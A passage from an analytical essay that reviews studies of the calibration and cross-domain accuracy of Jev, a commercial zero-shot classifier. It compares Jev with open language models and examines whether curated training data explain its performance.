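Deußer and colleagues chose 37 public datasets to cover the uses that TypeSafe advertises, including routing requests, moderating content and checking claims against documents. They turned each example into one request, 346,009 in all. For each dataset they wrote a single template, tried it on 20 examples from the training or validation data, and froze it before the full test. They gave Jev no example answers. The whole run cost $9.15. They also sent the same requests to two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and read the probabilities from the models' next-token predictions.

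The design is useful for judging calibration because nobody adjusted the questions to the test data, so the results resemble what a new user would get on the first day. All three models also answered identical requests, so a peculiarity of a dataset affects all of them. The design's main weakness is that TypeSafe may have trained on some of these public datasets.

| ECE by kind of question | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
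|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between options (22 datasets) | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| Single yes/no question (8 datasets) | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Many yes/no labels for each text | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |
| Average over 33 datasets | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.184 |

Each of the first three rows pools all the answers of one kind, and the last row gives every dataset equal weight. Jev is better calibrated than Qwen in two of the pooled comparisons, but the two are level on the average dataset. Deußer and colleagues trace Qwen's poor Choice figure mainly to the large multilingual datasets. TypeSafe's training method therefore did not make Jev better calibrated on the average dataset than Qwen, an ordinary open model whose probabilities anyone can read.

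The open model's calibration depends heavily on how its probabilities are obtained. When Duan and colleagues had Qwen write out its probabilities, it had an ECE of 0.170 on their own collection of 36 datasets, against 0.053 for Jev. They also trained Qwen, without any labelled answers, to give immediately the answers it would otherwise reach after a long chain of reasoning. The resulting model had an ECE of 0.015. So good average calibration over many tasks doesn't require TypeSafe's method, though it is weak evidence of good calibration for any one user.

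### What the averages hide

Jev's Choice probabilities had an ECE of 0.03 or less on 11 of the 22 datasets and 0.05 or less on 14. The unweighted mean across all 22 was 0.061, more than twice the pooled ECE. Jev was usually overconfident, with average confidence higher than its accuracy on 20 of the datasets.

Calibration error tended to be larger where accuracy was lower (rank correlation −0.83). This is partly because a model that is almost always right and gives probabilities close to 1 can't have a large ECE. It also fits the spam table, where users disagree about ambiguous inputs but not decisive ones. The worst case was the emotion dataset, with an ECE of 0.279. Its labels come from the hashtags people put on their tweets, so the right probability depends on tagging habits that aren't evident from the text. Qwen's ECE on this dataset was similar (0.249), and Gemma's was higher (0.401).

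Pooling hides more of the error for single yes/no questions, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The ECEs of the separate datasets, weighted by size, average about 0.09, while the pooled ECE is 0.052. Jev's average probability of yes was slightly too low overall, at 0.465 when the true share was 0.518, but its probabilities must have been too high for some kinds of data and too low for others.

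Jev's errors went in opposite directions on two small datasets. In the prompt-injection test, about half of the inputs were attacks. Jev missed half of these attacks, and its probabilities for them were too low. In a set of 755 clauses from German consumer contracts, only 4.9% were void under German law, and Jev's ECE was 0.264. Only the void clauses could have received too low a probability, so underestimates account for at most 0.049 of that error. Jev's average probability must therefore have been above 0.21, more than four times the true share.

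The probabilities are too low where the label is common and too high where it is rare, as Molas's argument would lead one to expect. This is not proof, because the tasks differ in much more than their base rates. For example, judging whether a German contract clause is void takes legal knowledge, and Jev ranked the clauses poorly, with an AUROC of 0.784. But a tester can create a base-rate conflict from a single dataset by discarding nine tenths of the attacks at random. Jev's answers to the remaining inputs stay the same, while the share of attacks among the inputs at each probability falls. Probabilities that were calibrated on the full dataset are therefore miscalibrated on the reduced one, except where they are close to 0 or 1.

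### Many rare labels at once

Jev's largest errors came on tasks with many possible labels for each text. In one dataset, the task is to identify which of 28 emotions a Reddit comment expresses, and Deußer and colleagues sent 28 separate yes/no questions for each comment. Two other datasets cover eight kinds of harmful content and eight kinds of unfair contract term. On average, Jev gave each label a probability of 0.209, but only 4.1% of the labels applied.

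Jev answers each question separately, so its probabilities don't account for the fact that a comment usually expresses only one or two of the 28 emotions. Each probability may be reasonable for someone who asks about a single emotion because they already suspect it. Someone who asks about all 28 for every comment faces a much lower base rate, but the question is worded the same way. TypeSafe may have trained Jev on yes/no questions for which yes was much more common than 4%. The two open models' probabilities were also far too high in this setting, so the problem is not specific to Jev.

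The ranking survived. Jev's average AUROC per label was 0.873 for emotions and 0.994 for unfair contract terms. Deußer and colleagues therefore kept the probabilities as they were and looked for better thresholds. For each question they chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score on 1,000 training or validation examples, then applied it to the test data:

| Task | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | F1 at the tuned threshold |
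|---|---|---|
| Unfair contract terms | 0.499 | 0.748 |
| Emotions (average over labels) | 0.243 | 0.353 |
| Attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards | 0.717 | 0.833 |
| Toxic messages to a chatbot | 0.786 | 0.793 |
| Void clauses in German contracts | 0.204 | 0.204 |

The median tuned threshold for the 28 emotions was 0.86, which alone shows that the probabilities were too high. If probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1, so it is never above 0.5.

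Tuning the threshold helped most where Jev ranked the cases well but gave the wrong probabilities. It did nothing for the German clauses, because no threshold can separate cases that the classifier ranks badly. Tuning also lowered Qwen's score for bypass attempts from 0.743 to 0.726, since the best threshold on 1,000 examples is not always the best on the rest.

Tuning the threshold corrects the decision whether to flag a message, but it leaves the probabilities wrong. A company still has to recalibrate if it wants to add up expected losses or compare the risk of two messages in money. Islam found that fitting one temperature to 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error on the banking data by a third. Temperature scaling suits overconfident Choice answers like these. For rare labels, the error is mostly a shift in one direction, so Platt scaling is more suitable.

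Any such repair is specific to one version of the model. Deußer and colleagues tested version 1.13.0. In *Jev*, the announcement of version 1.14.0, TypeSafe AI promised small improvements to everything and said that requests for the latest version would switch to the new one within a week. A company that had fitted a threshold or a temperature to the old version would then have applied it to different probabilities without noticing, unless it had fixed the version number in its requests. TypeSafe also wrote that it dislikes public benchmarks, and instead offered internal measurements, which it warned are probably biased towards its own models.

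### Does calibration carry over to a new field?

The datasets in the Jev tests may overlap with its training data, which makes it hard to say what happens in a field that is really new to a model. Igoe and colleagues could control this, because they trained their own. Each of their cases consists of a biological hypothesis and up to 16 results from related experiments, and the model has to give the probability that a direct test supports the hypothesis. The cases come from three fields:

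- whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in cancer cells
- whether a line of cancer cells depends on a particular gene
- whether a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a given direction

Existing models ranked these hypotheses fairly well but gave poor probabilities. Claude Opus 5 had an AUROC of 0.752 and GPT-5.6-Sol 0.737, but neither had a Brier score better than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. Igoe and colleagues then replaced the text output of an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a single number and trained it on 32,000 cases from each field by minimizing the log loss. The trained model had an AUROC of 0.820 and a Brier score of 0.177.

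To test transfer, they trained the same kind of classifier on two of the fields and tested it on the one left out. By Brier score, it kept 70% of the full model's performance on drug effects but only 26% on genetic variants. Splitting the Brier score into its parts showed that calibration carried over to the new field but discrimination didn't. The classifier still gave probabilities of about the right size, but it hadn't learned what it needed to rank the hypotheses.

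The classifier was well calibrated on data unlike any it had learned from, but this need not contradict Molas. Igoe and colleagues had built every field so that exactly half of the hypotheses were supported, so the base rate stayed at 50% even though the subject changed between training and testing. With that base rate, a classifier that is poor at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones can stay calibrated by keeping its probabilities close to 0.5.

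A new user's data can differ from the training data in subject and in base rate, and the experiment separates these effects. An unfamiliar subject mainly worsened the classifier's ranking. The balanced design ruled out a different base rate, which would have biased the classifier's probabilities as the label-shift formula describes.

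## What is the case that curated training data explains good performance across domains?

Jev sorts bank enquiries, film reviews and exam questions without having trained on any user's examples. A natural explanation is that TypeSafe AI picked its training data with unusual care. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A classifier inherits the skew of its training sample.
2. Jev does well in many domains without further training.
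3. So its training sample must have represented those domains.
4. Nobody gets a sample that broad by accident, so somebody must have curated it.

The word "represented" is too strong. A skewed sample biases probabilities, as with the spam filter that gave 0.90 where 0.32 was right. But Jev's success across domains is mostly in picking the right label, and coverage is usually enough for that. Good accuracy therefore suggests at most that Jev's training data contained plenty of each kind of case, in whatever proportions. With "covered" in place of "represented", the argument rests on two testable claims: that models do well where their training data have coverage and badly elsewhere, and that curation supplies the coverage.

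Hardly anyone seems to have made the whole argument about Jev in print. Almeida credits a new architecture and the company's own training method. Li and Wang (2026), in *Jeva*, present an open competitor that beats Jev on several tests, and also credit architecture. In a test of matching a bank enquiry to one of 16 candidate intents, or to none of them, Jeva was right 91.6% of the time and Jev 82.5%. Deußer and colleagues decline to attribute Jev's lead over the open models to any one property, because TypeSafe discloses so little about Jev.

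Parts of the argument are easier to find. Slides by the engineer Phil Calçado, *Jev and System One Models*, include the line "everything is in-distribution", which seems to mean that general-purpose models do well because their training data already contain cases like the ones people test them on. In his essay *statistical distribution is all you need to understand about ais*, Damien Henry similarly argues that language models appear able to do new tasks because their training data cover so much of the internet. Both claims are about the breadth of the training data, which doesn't require curation.

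*Jev in the Wild* (2026), a study of public projects that use Jev, comes closer to making the case for curation. It cites research on instruction tuning, in which developers train a language model on many different tasks written in ordinary language, and the model gets better at tasks it wasn't trained on. Someone has to write or assemble those tasks, so they are curated data. Almeida worked at OpenAI on making language models follow instructions, so one can reasonably guess that Jev's training included something similar, but TypeSafe hasn't confirmed it.

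The boldest statement of this case concerns CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that classifies images using labels described in words. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2024) write in *Demystifying CLIP Data* that they believe CLIP's success comes mainly from its data, not from its architecture or training objective. Most of the best evidence also comes from CLIP and its relatives, because researchers can inspect and change the data behind some of those models.

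### Accuracy follows the number of examples

CLIP learns from images paired with captions. Training adjusts one network for images and another for text until the two produce similar lists of numbers for an image and its caption. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each label, such as "A photo of a tench", and the model picks the caption that fits the image best. The user supplies no examples, but the training data may have contained thousands of captioned photos of tench.

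In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how a model's performance on a concept relates to how often that concept occurs in training data. They counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets occur in five public training datasets. An image-caption pair counted only if the caption named the concept and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture, because captions and pictures often disagree. They compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

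Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the number of examples grew tenfold:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training examples})$$

Suppose that 1,000 examples of a concept give 40% accuracy and 10,000 give 50%. Reaching 60% then takes 100,000 examples, and reaching 70% takes a million. This pattern, in which each tenfold increase in examples adds the same number of percentage points, held in all 16 comparisons, which covered different networks, tasks, training datasets and scoring methods.

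Another explanation is that models might do well on common concepts because their training images, being more numerous, are more likely to include near copies of the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues took a training set of 200 million image-caption pairs, removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets and trained again. Accuracy fell a great deal, but the number of training examples of a concept still predicted accuracy on it. The pattern also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions, with a mix of concepts quite unlike the web's. They also built a test set of concepts that are rare in the training data. Every model did much worse on it, including models trained on private datasets.

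These results support the claim about coverage, but each point in the comparisons is an average over many concepts, so the counts are better for predicting performance on a group of concepts than on any one of them.

The same study offers little support for the idea that curation explains good performance. The five datasets were collected, filtered and cleaned in very different ways. One leaves out proper nouns, for example, while another pairs images from across the web with whatever descriptions their uploaders typed. Yet concepts that were common in one dataset were usually common in the others, and all five had a long tail of rare ones. The relative frequency of concepts still followed the web, and Udandarao and colleagues conclude that developers would have to rebalance the concepts explicitly to change this.

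### Experiments that change the mix

Stronger evidence comes from researchers who build the training data themselves and change one thing at a time. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the earlier work. Fang and colleagues found in 2022 that CLIP performs well on unfamiliar kinds of images mainly because of what its training data contain. The amount of data, the use of captions instead of category labels, and the loss function all mattered little. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later removed everything except natural images from the training data, and CLIP's performance on unfamiliar kinds of images fell to about the level of networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

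To find out how the mixture produces this effect, Kempf and colleagues added images in other styles (clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches) to a dataset that was almost all photographs. They kept the total size, the network and the mix of object classes comparable. In the main test, the models had to name the object in a sketch. The sketches all came from one group of classes, but the possible answers also included other classes.

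| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs, plus sketches of other possible answers | 19.2% |
| Photographs, plus sketches of things that weren't possible answers | 27.1% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs and four other styles, plus sketches of other possible answers | 28.1% |
| Photographs and four other styles, plus sketches of things that weren't possible answers | 36.9% |
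| Photographs and four other styles, plus sketches of all possible answers | 44.3% |

Adding four other styles to the training data raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, though the data still contained almost no sketches. So a training sample can help with a kind of image that it barely contains, if it contains related kinds. Good performance in a domain is therefore weaker evidence that the training data covered it, because some of a model's good results may come from neighbouring domains. The other styles made up for only part of the missing data, since models also trained on sketches of the right objects reached 44.3%.

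Accuracy fell slightly when the added sketches showed only possible answers that weren't in the test. The researchers suspected that the models had learned a shortcut, that anything drawn as a sketch belongs to one of the classes they had seen as sketches. This is a base-rate error limited to one style of image, because the training sketches included none of the classes in the test. To check, the researchers instead added sketches of things that weren't possible answers, and accuracy was about seven points higher than with no sketches.

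This supports curation, since a developer can gain a lot by choosing sketches well but may gain nothing by adding whatever is at hand. Individual styles also differed in value, and some slightly reduced accuracy on the test style. But choosing well has limits, as the models did badly on quick drawings even with the most varied training data.

The training mixture doesn't fully explain good performance across domains. Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers, without captions, on the same mixtures. These classifiers improved with variety too, but CLIP performed better throughout. This result is in some tension with Fang and colleagues' finding that captions contribute little, and it suggests that how a model learns still accounts for part of its performance across domains.

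### Small models with the right data

DNA models provide a test outside images. They learn from long stretches of genetic sequence, much as language models learn from text, and biologists then use them to recognise features such as the switches that turn genes on. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compared 40 of these models on 100 tasks by training a logistic regression on the numbers each model produced from the sequences. This measures what a model learned beforehand, though it isn't zero-shot, because the logistic regression needs labelled examples. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

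MutBERT, which has 86 million parameters and was trained on human DNA, scored 0.529 on average. Evo-1, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on the DNA of bacteria and similar organisms, was among the weakest models in several categories. Twelve of the 13 categories concern organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants, so Evo-1's training data was a poor match for most of them, and its larger size didn't make up for that.

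This comparison is weaker evidence about training data than it looks, because Evo-1 also has an unusual architecture, which Ledneva and colleagues warn may partly explain its poor results. They therefore looked for models that shared an architecture and a way of dividing up sequences but differed in training data. Two models trained on DNA from many species, including animals and plants, averaged 0.512, while a matched model trained on microbes scored 0.427. The gap was widest, at 0.222, for finding splice sites, the places where a cell cuts a gene's transcript to remove the parts it doesn't need. Bacteria rarely do this, so their DNA offers few examples to learn from.

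Training on data from beyond the right domain helped only a little. In six matched pairs, training on many species beat training on human DNA alone by an average of 0.018. In the benchmark's one comparison of curation, a model trained on a curated set of genes from organisms with nuclei beat one trained on a broad mixture of species by 0.063. Ledneva and colleagues think this is consistent with a benefit from curation, but point out that it is only one pair and that the two models may also differ in other training choices.

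Larger models still tended to score higher. Across all 40 models, the rank correlation between size and average score was 0.573, and it rose to 0.694 without Evo-1. A large model's good performance across many domains therefore doesn't by itself show whether the data or the size is responsible.

Comparisons between language models are harder to control. In *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) questioned models repeatedly until they stopped producing new facts about a topic, then compared the facts. Three models from different companies, each with around 7 billion parameters, had different knowledge profiles, which Yang and colleagues attributed to the composition of their training data. That is plausible, but the models also differ in architecture and training method. The same study included a cleaner comparison between two versions of one company's model. The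 version specialized in writing code was more accurate at first but ran out of correct facts sooner than the general version.

### Jev in languages it hardly knows

Nobody outside TypeSafe can count the examples in Jev's training data, but its performance in different languages gives an indirect test, because we know roughly which languages have a lot of text online. If accuracy depends on coverage, Jev should do well in those languages and badly in the rest, even on identical questions.

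Deußer and colleagues found this pattern on Belebele, a reading test with the same four-option questions in 122 language varieties. Jev answered 97.2% of them correctly in English and 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde; guessing would give 25%. Its median accuracy across the varieties was 91.1%, with at least 90% in 71 of them and below 70% in ten, so its accuracy is near the top of the range for most of the world's well-documented languages.

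The results on other tasks were similar:

| Test | Best-documented languages | Weakest result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions (Belebele) | 97.2% (English) | 37.4% (Nigerian Fulfulde) | 25% |
| Topic of a sentence (SIB-200) | 91–92% | 19.6% (Santali, Ol Chiki script) | 14% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (AfriXNLI) | 90.5% (English) | 33.8% (weakest of 16 African languages) | 33% |

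Languages with low scores on the reading questions tended to have low scores on the topic task too, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across 117 varieties. Deußer and colleagues infer that the difficulty lies in the language, not the task. But both tests use the same set of translated sentences, so a poor translation into Fulfulde, for example, would lower both scores. Unfamiliar scripts can't fully explain the low scores, since many of the weakest languages use the Latin alphabet.

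*Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem. It tested how well Jev judged the sentiment or emotion of sentences that native speakers had translated from Indonesian into regional languages such as Javanese, Acehnese and Buginese. The researchers registered their hypotheses before looking at the test data.

They measured how many sequences of letters each sentence shared with its Indonesian original. In all three datasets, Jev was right more often on sentences that shared more sequences. They then gave it the Indonesian original in place of the regional-language version, and its accuracy rose by up to 37.2 percentage points, with the largest gains for the languages furthest from Indonesian. Since the content and the correct answer stayed the same, only the language can explain the difference.

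The overlap result suggests that Jev copes with a poorly covered language by relying on a well-covered relative, much as the image models recognised sketches after training on clip art and paintings. This can work well. On one of the datasets, the researchers trained other classifiers on up to 500 labelled sentences in each regional language, and in nine of ten languages none of them demonstrably matched Jev, which had no labelled sentences.

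Jev's calibration held up better than its accuracy. Its expected calibration error was not higher in regional languages than in Indonesian, although Fadli and colleagues had predicted it would be, as an earlier audit had found for Russian compared with English. But Jev became worse at giving its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. Igoe and colleagues found the same pattern in an unfamiliar field of biology. Every language version in Fadli and colleagues' study contained the same sentences, so the shares of the labels again stayed fixed and the study doesn't test a change of base rate.

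The language results are good evidence that Jev's performance depends on what its training data contained, but they do little to show that TypeSafe balanced those data on purpose, at least by language. An uncurated web sample would have plenty of English and hardly any Fulfulde, and would produce the same ranking. TypeSafe describes English as Jev's primary language. The two open models that Deußer and colleagues tested also did worse in languages with little text online.

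### What curation adds

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on curation. OpenAI had described how it collected CLIP's 400 million image-caption pairs in a few sentences but had not released them. Xu and colleagues rebuilt the procedure and applied it to pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages:

1. Make a list of 500,000 words and phrases, taken from Wikipedia and from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning.
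2. Keep only pairs whose caption contains at least one entry from the list. This removed about half of the English pairs.
3. Limit each entry to about 20,000 pairs. Entries with fewer keep all of theirs.

Most of the balancing comes from the limit of 20,000 captions per entry. The word "photo" occurred in 54 million of the captions that passed the second step, so a caption that contains no other entry has about one chance in 2,700 of being kept. A caption that also names an obscure fish is certain to be kept if fewer than 20,000 captions name that fish.

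The researchers then trained the same network for the same number of steps on different data and tested it on ImageNet, with no further training:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.1 billion pairs as found | 54.1% |
| 400 million English pairs, otherwise as found | 57.4% |
| 400 million pairs that match the list | 60.8% |
| 400 million pairs that match the list, balanced | 65.5% |
| OpenAI's own 400 million pairs | 63.4% |
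| LAION, a public dataset of 407 million pairs | 60.0% |

With the same amount of English data, matching captions to the list added 3.4 points and balancing added another 4.7. The largest dataset did worst. Because only the data changed, these results are much better evidence for the effect of curation than any comparison of finished models.

The line that Udandarao and colleagues found explains why balancing should help. If accuracy rises equally with every tenfold increase in examples, cutting a very common concept from 10 million examples to 1 million lowers its accuracy by as much as a rare concept gains by going from 100 to 1,000. But the cut makes room for 9 million other examples, enough to give 10,000 rare concepts that increase. This works only if the extra examples exist, and Xu and colleagues found no matching caption for 114,000 of the 500,000 entries on the list.

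Curation can also reduce coverage. Xu and colleagues warn that a filter against captions with many digits discards dates and serial numbers, along with the images that teach a model to read numbers. A filter against captions shorter than five letters discards "dog". They criticize LAION and DataComp, a 2023 project by Gadre and colleagues, more sharply because both used CLIP to help select web pairs. Filtering with CLIP passes on whatever it learned from its private training data, including biases that nobody can examine. In the test by Udandarao and colleagues, models trained on DataComp's billion pairs were among those that did much worse on rare concepts, so filtering the web well doesn't remove its long tail.

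The choice of test favours the curated data, because ImageNet takes its category names from WordNet and the curators' list contains all of WordNet. The curators were therefore collecting images for the same words that the test uses as labels. Dropping non-English captions likewise helps on a test with English labels, but would hurt on one with Indonesian labels. These advantages explain only part of the result, since the balanced data also did better than OpenAI's on other standard benchmarks. But they show that curation always favours some uses, and a developer who picks a different list will get a model that is good at different things.

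### Balanced data are less representative

These results are a problem for the original argument, which is that a model's training data appear to have been representative, so somebody curated them. The curation that works best here makes the data less representative of their source. In the pool from which Xu and colleagues drew their pairs, 3.2% of the entries accounted for 94.5% of all matches. After balancing, a common word like "photo" has lost most of its share. The dataset also shrank to a quarter of its size, so a rare entry that kept every caption has four times its former share.

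Developers have no reason to preserve the web's proportions, because no user wants to classify a random sample of web pages. But the proportions of the balanced sample, which come from a list of words and a limit of 20,000, don't match those of any user's cases either. They resemble those of ImageNet's test images, which include the same number for every category, so balancing helps more on a benchmark of that kind than it would in most real uses.

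The balanced email sample in the first section, with its surplus of fake invoices, had the same property. Balancing by concept causes a milder and messier version of the same distortion. It selects pairs by their captions, and a pair may match several entries, so there is no single base rate to divide out afterwards.

Curated data are a good explanation for why a model picks the right label in many domains. They explain calibrated probabilities only if the curators also matched the proportions of the cases the model would be used on, and Molas shows that no developer can do this for every customer at once.

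## What is the case against that explanation?

The argument for curated data is that Jev's success in many domains implies wide coverage in its training data, which in turn implies careful selection. But coverage may not explain the success, since good performance can also come from a model's size, its training method or the way a user reads its probabilities. Wide coverage also doesn't require careful selection. Developers of large language models get it by training on much of the web, without choosing data for a particular task.

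### Open models with no extra training

Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested eleven open language models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The tasks were to sort bank enquiries into 77 intents, requests to a digital assistant into 151, newsgroup posts by topic and film reviews by sentiment, and to check claims against evidence. The models saw no examples and had no further training. Cook and Song tried thirty ways of getting a label and a confidence from a model, and compared the best combinations with Jev:

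| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.802 | 0.775 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.751 | 0.793 | 0.053 | 0.142 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 0.788 | 0.801 | 0.086 | 0.134 |

AUROC here measures how well a model's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones. Gemma picked the right label slightly more often than Jev, but its confidence was much less reliable. Qwen was better calibrated than Jev but less accurate. No combination beat Jev at both choosing labels and ranking its own answers. The comparison also slightly favors the open models, because Cook and Song picked the best of about 300 combinations by their scores on the test data, while Jev had one attempt.

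In the larger comparison by Deußer and colleagues, Jev beat Qwen3.8-27B on 27 of 37 datasets, lost on nine and tied on one. The two models' 95% intervals didn't overlap on 11 datasets, and Jev led on all of them. Most of the gaps were small. If a hundredth of accuracy, F1 or correlation counts as one point, Jev's median lead over the 37 datasets was 1 point. It had big leads on a few tasks, with 15.1 points on WinoGrande, which tests which of two things a sentence refers to, 10.1 on the exam questions of MMLU, and 8.9 on reading questions in 122 language varieties. It also led by 20.4 points on detecting void German contract clauses, but only because Qwen never flagged a clause and so scored zero.

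*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeats seven political science studies and reports similar results. Jev labelled texts about as well as a mid-priced commercial language model and often as well as open models that researchers can run themselves. Its performance wasn't consistently different from that of Qwen3.8-27B.

A general language model that nobody prepared for Jev's kind of question gets close to Jev on most tasks. That weakens the inference from coverage to curation, because such a model's coverage could come from the amount of text it was trained on. Size probably matters as well. Gemma-4-E4B, with about 4 billion effective parameters, scored below Jev on all 37 datasets, and TypeSafe describes Jev as "neither small nor an LLM", according to Tang and Zheng.

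A defender of the curation argument can point to a task where the open models failed. *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring* (2026) describes a test in which Jev had to pick the right sentence from a list of candidates that a device had decoded from brain signals. Three open models, given the same typed question, did no better than the decoder alone. When Jev departed from the decoder's first choice, it picked the true sentence 26.6% of the time, compared with 0.2–2.4% for the open models. But one of those models, OPT-6.7b, dates from 2022, so the gap may reflect four years of progress in language models as much as TypeSafe's choice of data.

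### Is a general language model free of curation?

The defender's better reply is that developers trained Gemma and Qwen on web text and then instruction-tuned them on examples that someone had to write or select. The relevant comparison is therefore between a language model before and after instruction tuning.

Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) made this case in *Releasing the Inner Jev*. They built a test of 2,352 questions of the kinds Jev answers and scored models out of 100, averaging a measure of accuracy (corrected for guessing) and a measure of calibration. With the same plain prompt, Gemma 4 31B scored 64.0 before instruction tuning and 78.9 after it. Jev scored 80.1. Training the earlier version of Gemma on 400 batches of typed questions raised its score only to 70.3, well below the 78.9 that the instruction-tuned version reached without that training.

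This is strong evidence that web text alone doesn't make a good general classifier, at least not one that a user can simply question, but it is weaker evidence about why. The earlier version may encode many of the answers but be bad at giving them in the required form. If so, instruction tuning trained it to follow the format and added little coverage. This stage of training can include reinforcement learning as well as written examples. The instructions were also meant for a general assistant. If TypeSafe started from a model of this kind, Jev's breadth could come entirely from another company's curation.

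### The way users read the probabilities

Some differences between classifiers have nothing to do with training. The usual way to classify with a language model is to keep only the labels' probabilities and rescale them. Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026) point out in *The Silent Vote* that this discards the probability the model gives to synonyms. Suppose a model reads a comment and gives the next word a probability of 0.20 for "joy", 0.10 for "delight", 0.05 for "sadness" and 0.30 for "grief". If the labels are joy and sadness, the usual method keeps 0.20 and 0.05, so joy gets 0.80 after rescaling. Adding each synonym's probability to its label gives 0.30 and 0.35, so joy gets 0.46.

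Their method does this automatically. It takes the 50 most likely next tokens, measures how close each one is to every label in the model's internal representation, and assigns each token's probability to the labels it resembles. On Reddit comments with 28 possible emotions, this cut the ECE of Qwen-3-1.7B from 0.574 to 0.069 and raised its AUROC from 0.712 to 0.763. The model's weights, and therefore its training data, were the same in both cases.

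Badhe and colleagues tested only two small models, and the effect should be much smaller when the prompt asks for a letter code instead of a word. In the tests by Geuter and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B put 99.99% of its next-token probability on the answer letters, leaving almost none to discard. Its letter probabilities were still far too extreme. The best temperature for yes/no questions was 7.2, which turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.65. Temperature scaling alone raised Gemma's score from 72.9 to 79.6, closing nearly all of the gap to Jev.

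Cook and Song found that the method of reading rarely made a significant difference to accuracy, although replacing the labels with letters lowered it by 3 to 6 points on average. The method mattered much more for discrimination. Methods that read token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, while asking the model how sure it was, or sampling several answers, gave 0.57 to 0.66.

The defender can accept that good calibration tells us little about a developer's data, because fitting a single number can produce most of that calibration. But no way of reading probabilities can make a model pick the right intent out of 77 if the network hasn't learned to tell the intents apart.

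### What the open recipes gained from data

Two groups have published complete recipes for models like Jev, including their training data. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, started without any training. They numbered the options in the prompt, began the model's reply with "Best answer: [", and calculated how likely each number was to come next. Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, correctly answered 188 of the 231 public questions (81.4%) in JevBench, a community benchmark for this type of model. Jev gets 86.6% on the same questions. Asking about each option separately, as another project did with Qwen3.5-4B, gave 76.2%.

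They then trained the model on public datasets that people had labelled, with no labels written by other models. They did this with three mixtures:

| Training data | Training steps | Accuracy on 77 bank intents | Accuracy on JevBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| Intent classification | 2,984 | 76.7% | 74.9% |
| Intents and reasoning questions | 938 | 73.9% | 77.1% |
| Intents, reasoning and long documents | 375 | 75.2% | 80.1% |

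Every mixture made the model better at sorting bank enquiries, since all three contained similar tasks, but worse on the broad benchmark. The mixture with the most training caused the largest decline, because a model trained only on intents learned to answer yes too readily. Li and Wagle conclude that fine-tuning improves a model only on the kinds of task in its training data, and can't supply knowledge that the original model lacks.

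That conclusion supports the explanation, because it means that the choice of data decides what a model is good at, and that eight times as many training steps on a narrow selection are worse than fewer on a varied one. But on the broad benchmark, the model did better before this training than after training on any of the three mixtures. Li and Wagle found one way to beat the original score. LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions to them, reached 84.0% when combined with a penalty for drifting away from the original model's behaviour, a gain of six correct answers on 231 questions.

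Geuter and colleagues used far more data. Their 261,561 training questions included 163,732 from an existing collection built mainly on 79 public tasks, 9,168 with the split of votes among human raters, 60,219 written by language models and 28,442 generated by a program that knew the exact answers. They also used LoRA, and minimized the ordinary log loss without any reinforcement learning. All four of their models improved on their own test:

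| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.6 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0 | 86.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 75.4 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.6 | 79.3 |

Jev's 80.1 is below three of the trained models. In an earlier version of the recipe, changes to the method hardly mattered. LoRA additions of four different sizes scored between 84.4 and 84.9, and training only the last step of the network, where it turns its internal representation into option scores, gave no improvement. Geuter and colleagues suggest that data matter more than the details of the method, since the newer version differs from the old one mainly in its data and length of training, and scores 4.1 points higher with the largest model. This is plausible, but they changed the data and the length of training at the same time, going from 400 training steps to 1,500. They also averaged the weights of three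 training runs, which the earlier version didn't do.

A user might notice little of the gain. On seven public datasets kept out of training, Gemma's average accuracy was 88.4% before training and 88.2% after it, while Jev's was 88.0%. The program that wrote training questions with exact answers also wrote some of the test questions, with different random numbers, so part of the 9.4-point gain may come from practice at one style of question. On six tests of general knowledge, Jev stayed ahead of the trained Gemma, with 92.9% against 89.5%.

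These results count against TypeSafe's own explanation as much as against the curation argument. A large open model reaches Jev's level on typed questions without a special architecture, reinforcement learning for calibration, or selected decision data. The experiments can't rule out that Jev benefited from all three, because nobody has compared a model trained with TypeSafe's method to the same model trained in the ordinary way.

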